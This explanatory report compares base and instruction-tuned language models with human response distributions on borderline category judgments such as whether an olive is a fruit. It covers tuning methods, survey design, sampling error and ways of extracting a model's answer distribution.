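# Base and instruction-tuned language models on borderline cases where people disagree

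## Base models, tuned models and borderline cases

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in two phases. They first train a neural network to predict text, which produces a base model. They then train it further on demonstrations, preferences or rewards until it behaves like an assistant, which produces a tuned model. Among other tasks, researchers compare the two on borderline cases, where it is unclear whether a concept applies even when the facts are known. When people judge such a case, some answer yes and others no. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. These probabilities may or may not match the proportions of people who give each answer, and tuning may change them.

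### Next-token prediction

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one, and these probabilities add up to 1. The probability of a longer passage follows by multiplication. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes it as a product with one factor per token:

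P(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. In training, the network receives real text, and its loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 for a token that had a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 for one that had 0.01. Pretraining adjusts the network's parameters to lower this loss over trillions of tokens.

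After a yes-or-no question, a base model assigns some probability to both answers. It might give the token "yes" a probability of 0.30 and "no" 0.20, with the rest spread over "it", "well", a line break and thousands of other tokens. Dividing the two probabilities by their sum, 0.50, gives yes a share of 60% and no a share of 40%. Someone chatting with the model sees only the single token that the software picks at each step, usually by a random draw weighted by these probabilities. Anyone who can run the model can read the probabilities themselves.

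A base model continues text, so it may not answer a question it is given. When Lambert prompted Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Asked for the capital of France, a base model may well respond with more questions about capitals. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) places three worked examples before each question to a base model so that an answer is the natural continuation.

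### From base model to assistant

Tuning usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The network still learns to predict the next token, but now from requests paired with the replies an assistant should give. A chat template, a fixed pattern of markers, shows where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and trained on some 13,000 prompts (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Newer collections are far larger, and other models write most of the replies. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose data and intermediate versions are all public. The team fine-tuned the smaller version of Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers,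 on about 2.3 million examples. Much of the reasoning in those examples came from Chinese models.

Preference tuning uses comparisons between answers. In its original form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. The developers then adjust the assistant so that its own answers earn higher scores. As Lambert sets it out, the standard objective is to maximise

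E[r(x, y)] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, E is the average over the answers the model generates, π is the model in training, and π_ref is a frozen copy of it from before this stage. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the copy's. A larger β keeps the model closer to the copy, even when moving further away would raise the reward.

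Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. To save money, they collected only one contractor's judgment for most comparisons, so the data seldom show where a second person would have chosen differently.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but doesn't use a reward model. It trains on pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected, and raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. These pairs don't always record a person's preference. For Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues used two models from Alibaba's Qwen family to answer 200,000 prompts, taking the chosen answers from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. They assumed that the larger model reasons better, and nobody compared the answers.

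Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model using a check instead of a preference. The model attempts a problem with a known answer, a verifier tests whether the attempt matches, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Ettinger and colleagues ran this stage on roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, using another language model as judge where no check was available. Borderline cases have no known answer to check against, so RLVR can change a model's judgment of them only as a side effect of training on something else.

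Developers do not always keep to this order. *Represented but misread* (2026), a comparison of base models with their tuned versions, follows three base models through every stage:

- OLMo 2 7B goes through SFT, DPO and then RLVR.
- Apertus 1.5 8B has reinforcement learning before DPO, and a further alignment stage at the end.
- OLMo 3 7B has several descendants, one of which goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning with no SFT at all.

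Lambert reports that by 2026 several developers were also training separate specialist models and merging their skills into one model. The companies behind the leading assistants do not publish their full training recipes, so evidence about what each stage does comes mostly from open models. The three above have only 7 or 8 billion parameters each.

The Olmo 3 base model was also trained on a good deal of assistant-style text. After the main run of pretraining, Ettinger and colleagues trained it on a further 100 billion tokens, into which they deliberately mixed instructions and written-out reasoning, some of it generated by OpenAI's models. In a trial run, this material raised the average score on their tests of base models from 48.8 to 50.7, so other developers have a reason to do the same. The model was still trained only to predict the next token and still counts as a base model, but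 comparing it with its tuned version may understate the effect of assistant-style text.

### Vagueness, ambiguity and ignorance

Philosophers widely agree that a term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*. Baldness is a stock example. Varzi (2003) writes in *Vagueness* that Picasso was clearly bald and the Count of Monte Cristo clearly was not, but that nothing in our use of the word fixes the number of hairs that divides them. Someone could count every hair on a thinning head and still not know whether to call the person bald.

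People can also disagree about a word because it is ambiguous. "Bat" names an animal and a piece of sports equipment, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) uses it as an example of a word that is ambiguous without being obviously vague. Two people who disagree about whether there is a bat in the garage may only need to ask which kind the other means, but they can't settle who is bald that way. A speaker can choose one sense of an ambiguous word and still use it literally, but can't make a vague word like "child" mean "person under eighteen" just by intending it.

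People may also be unsure because they lack a fact. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts "Mary has 11 siblings" with "Mary has many siblings". Someone who doesn't know the family may be unsure whether either sentence is true. Counting Mary's siblings settles the first but may leave the second as doubtful as before.

Real cases often mix missing facts, ambiguity and vagueness. A boy may look borderline obese until his mother works out his body mass index, which settles some such cases but not others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a borderline case "absolute" only if no possible inquiry could settle it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats vagueness as a form of ambiguity in which the rival meanings are very close together, such as "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm". Whichever theory is right, an experimenter can tell people the facts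 and the intended sense of the word. If they still disagree, vagueness is the most likely of the three causes.

In 1973 the linguist William Labov asked people to name drawings of containers. Emerson (2020) recounts in *What are the Goals of Distributional Semantics?* that they named typical cups and bowls consistently but wavered over objects too wide for a cup and too narrow for a bowl. People also disagree about whether an elevator is a vehicle, and some change their answer when asked again. A split in a group may therefore come from people with firm, opposing views, from people who are each undecided, or from a mix of both.

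### Spread, sharpening and boundary shift

In an invented example, researchers ask 100 people "Is an olive a fruit?", and 60 say yes and 40 say no. The question uses "fruit" in its everyday sense. Olives are plainly fruits in the botanical sense, so a real survey would have to specify which sense applies.

The response distribution is the share of people, or of a model's probability, that goes to each possible answer: here 0.60 for yes and 0.40 for no. Its spread is how evenly it divides among the answers. The usual measure of spread is entropy, which in bits is

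H = −Σ p · log₂ p

with the sum running over the answers. For a question with two answers, entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at an even split. The 100 people come close to that maximum:

H(60/40) = −(0.60 × log₂ 0.60 + 0.40 × log₂ 0.40) = 0.442 + 0.529 = 0.971 bits

A split of 99 to 1 has about a twelfth as much:

H(99/1) = −(0.99 × log₂ 0.99 + 0.01 × log₂ 0.01) = 0.014 + 0.066 = 0.081 bits

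Suppose a base model gives yes a probability of 60%, exactly matching the share of people who say yes. Tuning could move the model away from people's answers in two ways. The first is sharpening, in which the probabilities move towards 0 or 1 while the favoured answer stays the same. For example, the tuned model might answer yes 99% of the time. A researcher who recorded only the favoured answer would miss this change, although the probability of no has fallen from 40% to 1%. The second is a boundary shift, a change in the cases that the model counts as falling under a concept. The tuned model might favour no, so that olives now fall outside the concept. A boundary shift can occur without reducing the spread, or together with sharpening.

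| Olive example (invented) | Yes | No | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people, and the base model | 60% | 40% | 0.971 |
| Tuned model, sharpened | 99% | 1% | 0.081 |
| Tuned model, boundary shifted | 40% | 60% | 0.971 |
| Tuned model, both | 1% | 99% | 0.081 |

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science models "tall" as "taller than some threshold", where the threshold follows a bell curve centred on 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The probability that a man counts as tall then follows an S-shaped curve, rising from 16% at 175 cm to 50% at 180 cm and 84% at 185 cm. Sharpening makes this curve steeper. With a standard deviation of 1 cm, the probability is already 84% at 181 cm and practically 100% at 185 cm. A boundary shift moves the curve sideways. If the centre moves to 185 cm and the standard deviation stays at 5 cm, the probability for a man of 180 cm falls from 50%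 to 16%.

Researchers can first test whether the spread of a base model's answers matches that of people's answers. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call a model "distributionally pluralistic" with respect to a population if it is as likely to give each response as that population is. They expect next-token training on a population's text to move a model towards such a match. A match is useful for piloting a survey or simulating a group of people, but they point out that it is undesirable where a model's behaviour has to be tightly controlled.

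Sorensen and colleagues offered early evidence that standard tuning methods may weaken the match between a model's answers and a population's. A weaker match could come from sharpening, meaning a narrower spread of answers, from a shift in the boundary, or from both.

A tuned model that answers yes 99% of the time may have lost any information about the 40 people who said no, or it may still have that information but not show it in its answer. In the second case, it might estimate about 60 yeses if asked how 100 people would judge the olive.

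## Choosing borderline cases and collecting human judgments

The olive survey was invented, but psychologists have asked real people similar questions since the 1970s. Their studies show how to find cases where people disagree, and how to tell whether the disagreement comes from vagueness or from something else.

### Cups and parachutes

Labov showed people drawings of containers shaped between a cup and a bowl, and they disagreed about what to call them. In his formula for the use of "cup", a container is a cup if the ratio of its depth to its width differs from 1 by no more than a certain limit. Each cup-like feature, such as a handle, raises the limit, so a wide container with a handle can still be a cup. People also switched from "cup" to "bowl" at a narrower shape when they imagined food in the container than when they imagined coffee. Researchers comparing people with a model therefore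 need to give both the same context, or they could mistake the effect of different wording for a difference in where people and the model draw the boundary.

*Natural categories* (McCloskey and Glucksberg, 1978) used words instead of drawings. Thirty Princeton undergraduates judged 540 pairs such as "apple–fruit", deciding whether the first item belonged to the second category. They judged all the pairs again about a month later. Another 24 students rated how typical each item was of its category. The first group agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber is not, but disagreed about whether bookends are.

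*A probabilistic threshold model* (Verheyen, Hampton and Storms, 2010) reports students' judgments, collected in two sessions, of whether three items were vehicles. Everyone accepted "car", nobody accepted "apartment", and no one changed their mind about either. "Parachute" had a typicality rating of 4.38 out of 10, and 52% of the answers for it were yes. Between the sessions, 30% of the students reversed their answer about it.

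That 30% helps to distinguish firm disagreement from random answering. If every student had held a firm view about parachutes, none would have reversed their answer, whereas about half would have if every student had answered at random with a 52% chance of yes each time (2 × 0.52 × 0.48 = 0.50). We would expect 30% if 40% of the students had firm views and the other 60% chose yes or no with equal probability, though other mixtures would also fit.

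Verheyen, Hampton and Storms model such mixtures with a formula from aptitude testing:

Pr(yes) = e^(α(β − θ)) / (1 + e^(α(β − θ)))

Here β is the item's similarity to the category, θ is the threshold that a particular person applies, and α sets how steeply the probability rises. With α = 1, a person says yes half the time to an item at their threshold and 95% of the time to an item three units above it. People with different thresholds disagree with each other, and a person whose threshold is close to an item may answer differently when asked again.

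### Which items to include

Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed 482 of McCloskey and Glucksberg's items and found that 324, about two thirds, had between 5% and 95% yes answers. The lists deliberately included many doubtful cases, so this doesn't mean that two thirds of everyday things are borderline.

A good list also needs clear cases. A model that gave yes a probability of 50% for everything would do well on a list of only borderline items, and only clear cases such as cars and apartments would reveal the problem. In *Effects of Classification Context on Categorization in Natural Categories*, Hampton, Dubois and Yeh (2006) used eight categories: fish, insects, furniture, tools, fruits, vegetables, sciences and sports. Each had 24 items, ranging from clear members through borderline cases to clear non-members. Several later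 studies reused these lists, including the one by Verheyen, Hampton and Storms, who gave a Dutch translation to 250 students in Leuven.

Researchers can also start from published data. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, digitised and released 449 of McCloskey and Glucksberg's items with their ratings. Public data are convenient, but they may end up in models' training data. New items written in the same way avoid that problem but require a new survey.

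### ChaosNLI and its 100 answers per item

Researchers who want many more answers per item often use ChaosNLI. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced this dataset, which has 100 answers to each of 4,645 items. About two thirds of the items test natural language inference (NLI). For these, people read a short text and a statement, then say whether the statement is definitely correct (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral). In one item, the text describes a person gliding with a huge parachute as the sun rises, and the statement is that the person is falling to safety. Fifty people answered "definitely correct" and fifty answered "neither".

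The NLI items come from two older datasets: SNLI, which uses image captions, and MNLI, which covers a wider range of speech and writing. Each item already had five labels, and Nie and colleagues chose items where only three of the five agreed. *SHALA-LLM* (2026), for example, still uses both sets of items.

Researchers often judge the quality of workers' answers by how well the workers agree, but they can't do this when they want to measure disagreement. Nie and colleagues therefore tested workers on easy items, on which more than 95% of 50 people had given the same answer. Newcomers had to get five of these right, then score at least 75% on another 10 to 12. From then on, about one item in ten was a hidden check. The researchers blocked anyone whose score on the checks fell below 75% or who missed four in a row. For the NLI items, 40% of applicants failed the entry test, and 14% failed the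 later checks.

Nie and colleagues tested whether the splits would repeat by giving a random sample of the items to 100 new people. The second group's majority answer matched the first group's on 94% of the SNLI items and 86% of the MNLI items, so even 100 judgments per item don't always establish which answer is most popular.

ChaosNLI is a better guide to collecting answers than to choosing questions about vague concepts. In another item, a woman wearing headphones sits on a bench, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Seven people called this definitely correct and 93 chose "neither". People could differ here even if "listening" and "music" were not vague, because the text leaves out whether anything is playing.

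### Five sources of disagreement

People can disagree about a case because of vagueness, ambiguity, missing knowledge, clashing values or error. The table gives a test for each source of disagreement, with invented examples about which activities are sports.

| Source | Example | Test | Result that points to this source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | People agree that a sport must be strenuous but differ on how strenuous | Fix the facts and the sense, then ask the same people again later | The split remains, and some people reverse their answers |
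| Ambiguity | One person means exercise, another a contest with rules | Spell out the intended sense | The split closes |
| Missing knowledge | Someone has never heard of orienteering | Describe the activity | The split closes |
| Clashing values | Someone says yes because they want hiking clubs to receive sports funding | Ask about the values separately, or change what depends on the answer | People's values predict their answers |
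| Error | Someone ticks the wrong box | Ask people for reasons, then have them judge those reasons later | They reject their own reason |

Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, treat disagreement as ambiguity when people apply different criteria, and as vagueness when they apply the same criterion with different cut-offs. They used a statistical model to find groups of people who order the items differently. In five of eight categories, two or more groups fitted the answers better than one, as Hampton and Passanisi (2015) report in *When Intensions Do not Map Onto Extensions*. For sports, one group accepted darts, chess and billiards about 80% of the time but hiking only 40%, and the other group showed the reverse pattern. Researchers could not have found this split from the totals for hiking alone, so they need to keep each person's answers to the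 whole list.

Retesting doesn't fully separate vagueness from ambiguity either. In *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, Verheyen, White and Égré (2019) had 60 students judge 132 pairs in two sessions. They attributed several of the reversals to students switching criteria between sessions. A student might judge by exercise on the first day and by rules on the second, while being sure how to apply each criterion.

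Stating which sense is meant tests more directly whether people disagree because they have different senses in mind. Hampton, Dubois and Yeh gave some people a practical purpose for classifying the items, others a technical or quasi-legal one, and the rest none. They measured how much the people in each condition disagreed with each other and with themselves. If an unstated purpose caused all the disagreement, stating one would remove it. According to *Age-Related Degree and Criteria Differences in Semantic Categorization*, a study of how older and younger adults apply category words, considerable differences between people remain even after researchers control for context and the speaker's goal.

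Researchers can identify missing knowledge by asking participants which items they don't know. Hampton gave 20 students the category lists and had them mark any unfamiliar word or thing before they classified the rest. The students could also answer that an item was "only technically speaking" a member of its category, which suits cases like the olive.

Clashing values matter most when an answer has consequences or expresses approval. They are common in the comparisons that developers use for preference tuning, where one person may prefer brevity and another empathy. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, cite an analysis of two such datasets in which more than 30% of the examples contained disagreement. Fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were purely errors. Facts and definitions alone won't resolve a disagreement over values, and people with firm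 values may give the same answer at every retest. It is more informative to ask them what they care about, separately from the case.

Error is the only source of disagreement that researchers would like to remove entirely. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) devised a way to find it. Four annotators gave one or more labels to each of 500 MNLI items from ChaosNLI and wrote a one-sentence reason for every label. At least a month later, each annotator saw all the reasons, including their own, without names and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if no one who had given it still accepted their own reason.

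The annotators upheld 1,712 of their 1,933 reasons, or 89%. Counting each label once per item, 129 of the 878 labels were errors. The average number of different labels on an item fell from 1.76 to 1.50, so some of the disagreement came from errors, but much of it remained. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the two rounds to estimate how difficult each item is and how consistently the annotators differ from one another.

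One item shows how hard it can be to tell an annotation error from a legitimate disagreement. In the text, a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece for preprints, and the statement is that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction because the text gives 5 or 6 cents, then rejected that reason in the second round. By Weber-Genzel and colleagues' rule, the label is an error, although two of the other three annotators found the reason sensible.

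In the second round, annotators judge whether a reason makes sense, rather than whether they would choose the same label again. A student who called a parachute a vehicle in March but not in April has not necessarily made a mistake, and might well accept the reasons for both answers. If researchers treated every reversal as an error, they would throw out the borderline cases they were looking for.

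### Yes or no, or a third option

A forced choice between yes and no hides how many people are undecided, because someone who is certain that chess is a sport and someone who leans slightly that way both answer yes. Adding an "unclear" option shows how many people are unsure, but not which way they lean.

Hampton, Aina and colleagues (2012), in *The Rumsfeld Effect*, tried both formats on the same 132 items. They gave 32 students the choice of yes or no, and 30 others the choice of "definitely yes", "maybe" or "definitely no". Their figures for chess as a sport work out as follows:

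| Format | Yes | Maybe | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 42% | not offered | 58% |
| Three options | 23% | 37% | 40% |

If the "maybe" answers were split equally between yes and no, the result would be 41.5% yes and 58.5% no, almost exactly the same as in the forced choice. This comparison covers only one item judged by two small groups, and undecided people may not divide evenly. But it shows how a forced choice can make a lot of doubt look like firm disagreement.

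Offering a "maybe" option did not make people more consistent, even though they could use it for all their doubtful cases. Hampton and colleagues retested both groups after two weeks and found that consistency was 83.2% with two options and 83.6% with three. To make the comparison fair, they merged "maybe" first with one side and then with the other, so that each calculation involved only two answers. People seem to find deciding whether something is definitely a sport as hard as deciding whether it is a sport.

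Questions of fact gave a different result in an earlier experiment with 32 students, where an "unsure" option raised consistency on general knowledge from 82% to 90%. Students who were unsure about a fact gave the same response a week later about 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for category questions. An "unsure" response that stays the same over time therefore suggests missing knowledge, while one that changes is more typical of borderline cases.

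In their last experiment, Hampton and colleagues combined the two formats in a scale with four options: certainly true, probably true, probably false and certainly false. This scale records both which way people lean and whether they are sure. Researchers can later reduce these answers to yes or no, but they can't work out how sure people were from yes-or-no answers alone.

In ChaosNLI, Nie and colleagues used a forced choice, telling workers who felt uncertain to pick the best category anyway. Choosing "neither" means judging that the text leaves the statement open, so the label doesn't stand for uncertainty. Weber-Genzel and colleagues, by contrast, allowed "I don't know", and their four annotators used it 331 times.

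### How many people to ask

The share of yes answers in a sample will usually miss the true share in the population. If p is the true share and n the number of people, the typical size of the miss is the standard error:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If 60% of the population would say yes, the standard error for a survey of 100 people is √(0.24 / 100) = 0.049, or about 5 percentage points. With 10 people it is about 15 points. Roughly 95% of samples fall within two standard errors of the true share, so a survey of 100 people would usually find between 50% and 70% saying yes. Halving the standard error takes four times as many people.

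McCloskey and Glucksberg's 30 students were enough to show that people disagree about parachutes, but not to show which answer was more common. When 30 people each answer once and split almost evenly, the standard error is 9 percentage points, so the 52% who said yes could easily have been 45%.

Many datasets have only three or five labels an item. For a question on which 60% of the population would say yes, the calculations give:

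| People asked | Standard error | Chance that most say no | Chance that everyone agrees | Average entropy measured (true value 0.97 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28 points | 35% | 28% | 0.66 bits |
| 5 | 22 points | 32% | 9% | 0.80 bits |
| 10 | 15 points | 17% | 0.6% | 0.89 bits |
| 100 | 5 points | 2% | almost none | 0.96 bits |

With five labels, the minority view gets the most labels almost a third of the time. In practice, when Nie and colleagues replaced five labels with 100, the most popular answer changed for 25% of their SNLI items and 32% of their MNLI items. Their items had originally split 3–2 or close to it, which makes a change most likely, and the new workers may also have differed from the old ones. For the woman with headphones, three of the five original labels were "definitely correct", but only seven of the 100 new workers chose that answer.

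The last column of the table shows that having few labels per item makes people look more united than they are, a bias that collecting more items won't remove. With three labels, a question that divides the population 60–40 gets unanimous answers 28% of the time, and its measured entropy averages only two thirds of the true value. A tuned model whose answers have too little spread would then look closer to people than it is.

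Small samples also make an accurate model look less accurate. If 60% of people would say yes and a model gave yes a probability of 60%, the model would still differ from the share found among five people by 17 points on average, and from the share among 100 people by about 4. Over hundreds of items, errors in the share of yes answers tend to cancel out, so a dataset with five labels per item can still show whether a model says yes too often overall, but not whether it has the right split on a single item such as olives.

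Errors cancel like this only if different people judge different items. Weber-Genzel and colleagues' four annotators each judged all 500 items, so if one of them is unusually strict, that affects the whole dataset. The standard error also doesn't account for the choice of whom to ask. Surveying a thousand Princeton undergraduates would give a very precise estimate of what Princeton undergraduates think, but a model trained on text from all over the world might differ from them for good reason.

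## Reading a response distribution out of each model

A survey gives a response distribution directly, such as 60 of 100 people saying an olive is a fruit and 40 saying it isn't. To get the equivalent from a model, researchers read its token probabilities, collect many replies, or ask it to estimate how people would split. They may also tell the model whose answer to give. These methods can produce very different figures for the same model because they don't all measure the same thing.

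### Token probabilities

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, follow the usual procedure. They end the prompt with a list of lettered answers and the word "Answer:", run the model once, and record the probability of each letter as the next token. They then divide each probability by the total for all the valid letters. Several tokens can stand for the same answer, such as "yes" with and without a capital letter, so Lee, An and Thorne (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?*, add up the probabilities of all such tokens before dividing.

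The result is the probability of each answer as the model's next token, given that the token is a valid answer. A single run is enough because nothing is sampled at random. But companies that sell access to a model often reveal only its most likely tokens. Lee and colleagues could see only the top five, so they had no probability for any answer outside them. This limit matters less when comparing base and tuned models. Closed models seldom have a public base version, so these comparisons mostly use models that anyone can download.

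### Repeated sampling

Lee and colleagues compared token probabilities with Monte Carlo estimation, in which they gave a model the same prompt repeatedly and counted its answers. They sampled 100 replies per item to match the 100 people who labeled each item in ChaosNLI. Sampling works with any model, even one whose probabilities are hidden, and with answers longer than one token.

A set of model replies has the same sampling error as a survey of that many people. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) describes a version of this method that uses only five replies, so it cannot produce a share between 60% and 80%.

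That version also used a temperature of 0.7. Temperature is a setting that changes the probabilities before each draw:

p′ᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

At a temperature of T = 1, the probabilities stay as they are. At T = 0.7, a 60% share of yes answers becomes 64%, and at T = 0.2 it becomes 88%. A researcher who samples at a low temperature would therefore find sharpening that the model's training didn't cause.

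If a model always replies with a bare yes or no, sampling at a temperature of 1 gives the same distribution as reading the token probabilities, apart from sampling error. The two methods can differ if the model writes something else first. After a paragraph of reasoning that favours yes, the probability of yes may be close to 1, although another run might have produced reasoning that favours no. Only repeated sampling captures this variation between runs.

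Lee and colleagues tried both methods on 300 ChaosNLI items. They measured the gap between a model and people partly by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two response distributions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Flan-T5-XXL, a tuned model from Google, scored 0.277 with either method when it answered with option numbers. Stable Vicuna, a chat model, scored 0.379 with token probabilities but 0.568 with sampling.

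When the models gave the name of an option instead of its number, the sampled distance fell to 0.244 for Flan-T5-XXL but rose from 0.349 to 0.376 for one version of OpenAI's GPT-3. No method was best for every model. The comparison included only tuned models, so it doesn't show which method suits base models.

### Verbalized distributions and personas

A verbalized distribution is the model's statement of what share of people would give each answer. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requests one by instructing the model "Do not answer as one participant", then asking for the distribution of answers in a group of people. This measures the model's forecast of people's answers rather than the variation in its own answers, which sampling measures.

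Sampled and verbalized distributions can differ widely. Wu and colleagues sampled ten replies per item and compared their variability with that of people's answers. GPT-5.2 had 72% as much variability as people, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38% and Claude Opus 10%. In text experiments, the median divergence between Gemini 3.1 Pro and people, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.29 with sampling and 0.11 with verbalized distributions. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports a similar contrast for travel destinations. A single verbalized reply covered about 35 airports, while repeated requests for one destination produced almost no variety.

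The choice of method can also change how models rank. Centaur-70B is a Llama base model further trained on data from psychology experiments. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), it came second when researchers sampled its answers and last when they asked for verbalized distributions. Most general-purpose models did better with verbalized distributions.

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, tested the methods on a question with a known answer. They told tuned models how often a biased coin lands heads and asked for a flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the odds the models had been given, although the models could state those odds correctly in words. Narrow token probabilities on the olive question may therefore reflect a general difficulty with producing random answers rather than anything specific to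 olives.

The models also came close to the right odds when they wrote out 30 flips in a row. This is another way to get a distribution, but each flip can depend on the ones before it, and 30 flips is a small sample. Meister and colleagues calculated that even 30 perfectly random draws from people's answers to the study's survey questions would differ from the true distribution by an average total variation distance of 0.115.

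A persona is a description of the person or group whose answer the model should give. Researchers can add one to any of the other methods to measure how the model represents that person or group. Meister and colleagues asked models to rate, as Democrats, how likely they were to read various books. The simulated Democrats chose "very unlikely" 13% of the time, compared with 33% for real ones. Showing the models how the group had answered five similar questions greatly reduced the gap.

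Personas pose a particular problem for borderline cases. If a researcher asks the model to answer as a strict person in half the prompts and as a lenient person in the other half, the model's answers may split because of the prompts. A neutral description of the people surveyed, such as "students in Leuven", avoids this.

### Verdicts and forecasts

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compares 45 models with people on 20 datasets, including ChaosNLI. It uses token probabilities for base models and verbalized distributions for tuned ones. An appendix justifies this choice by testing several tuned models both ways. For every one of them, verbalized distributions were closer to people's answers, and token probabilities often did worse than a uniform distribution. Base models did reasonably well with token probabilities. Their written answers are harder to use because base models follow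 instructions poorly, as *Look at the Text* (2024) points out.

This is a sensible way to measure how well each model can predict a survey. It is less suitable for measuring how tuning changed a model's judgments, because the base model has to pick an answer while the tuned model has to estimate how a group would answer. These are different questions, since someone can be certain that an olive is a fruit and still expect 40 people in 100 to disagree.

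The invented figures below show how this could mislead:

| Olive example (invented) | Own verdict: yes | Forecast for 100 people: yes |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 55% |
| Tuned model | 99% | 62% |

Comparing the two models' verdicts shows severe sharpening. Comparing their forecasts shows a small improvement, if 60% is the right figure for people. A researcher who instead compared the base model's verdict with the tuned model's forecast would see a change from 60% to 62% and conclude that tuning had almost no effect.

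In Hu and colleagues' procedure, both prompts begin by telling the model that it is "a group of individuals" with certain characteristics. Even the base model therefore chooses its one option on the group's behalf, and its answer is somewhere between its own judgment of the case and a prediction of what others would say.

Researchers can avoid the confound by asking both models the same question. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested how well 120 pairs of base and tuned models predict people's choices in bargaining and other games. In one variant, they asked both models in each pair to predict what a human would do, and they read token probabilities from both.

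### Probability on invalid answers

Normalising over the valid answers hides how much probability the model gave to everything else. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) found that base models from three families put about half of their probability on valid answers when the prompt contained no worked examples. The paper's tuning method, which trains models to match distributions, raised this to over 90%.

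The half of the probability that went to other tokens can change the result. In the example from the first section, a base model gave "yes" a probability of 0.30 and "no" 0.20, which normalises to 60% yes. If it also gave 0.15 to "not", as the start of "not really", counting that as a no would reduce the share of yes to 0.30 / 0.65, or 46%, and make "no" the favoured answer.

The format of the prompt greatly affects how much probability a model puts on valid answers. Hu and colleagues listed the options and ended the prompt with an opening bracket, so that a letter was the obvious continuation. With this format, even a base model with 0.5 billion parameters put 98% of its probability on valid answers. Shapira and colleagues ended their prompts with an unfinished line of JSON, a structured data format, in which only the decision was missing. When they replaced it with an unstructured ending,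 base models' probability on valid answers fell from about 90% to below 10%.

A different problem with tuned models is that they may open with "Sure" or refuse to answer. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the most probable letter with the answer the model went on to write. On opinion questions, the two differed up to 66% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and as little as 13% for the largest. These models date from 2023, and refusals accounted for much of the mismatch. Questions about olives should lead to fewer refusals, but researchers would have to read the replies to check.

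Worked examples encourage valid answers but can influence which answer the model gives. Wang and colleagues added a dummy example that ended in "Answer: C" to show the format. The largest Llama 2 model then had C as its most probable letter about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when they told it to start with a letter. Its written answers were more evenly divided. This influence is a particular risk for base models, which often need examples.

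### Preferences for a letter or position

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues asked 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey. Americans' answers split almost evenly on some of these questions, such as their sex, and are almost all the same on others, such as whether they have given birth in the past year. But each base model's answers had roughly the same entropy on every question.

To find out why, the researchers shuffled the answers among the letters. With two answers, a model with no preference for A would choose it half the time on average. Every model's rate differed substantially from half, and tuned models preferred A about as strongly as base models did.

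The standard remedy is to ask the question with the answers in every possible order and average the results. After this adjustment, base models' answers were split almost evenly on every question. Tuned models' answers varied more between questions but were not consistently closer to the census.

Averaging over the two answer orders can make a model that ignores the question seem to match people well on borderline cases, where people's answers may also be close to an even split. For example, a model that always chooses A says an olive is a fruit when A means yes and says it isn't when A means no. Its average is 50% yes, with the maximum entropy of 1 bit, although its entropy in each order is 0. Including clear cases in the list would reveal the mismatch, because people mostly agree on those.

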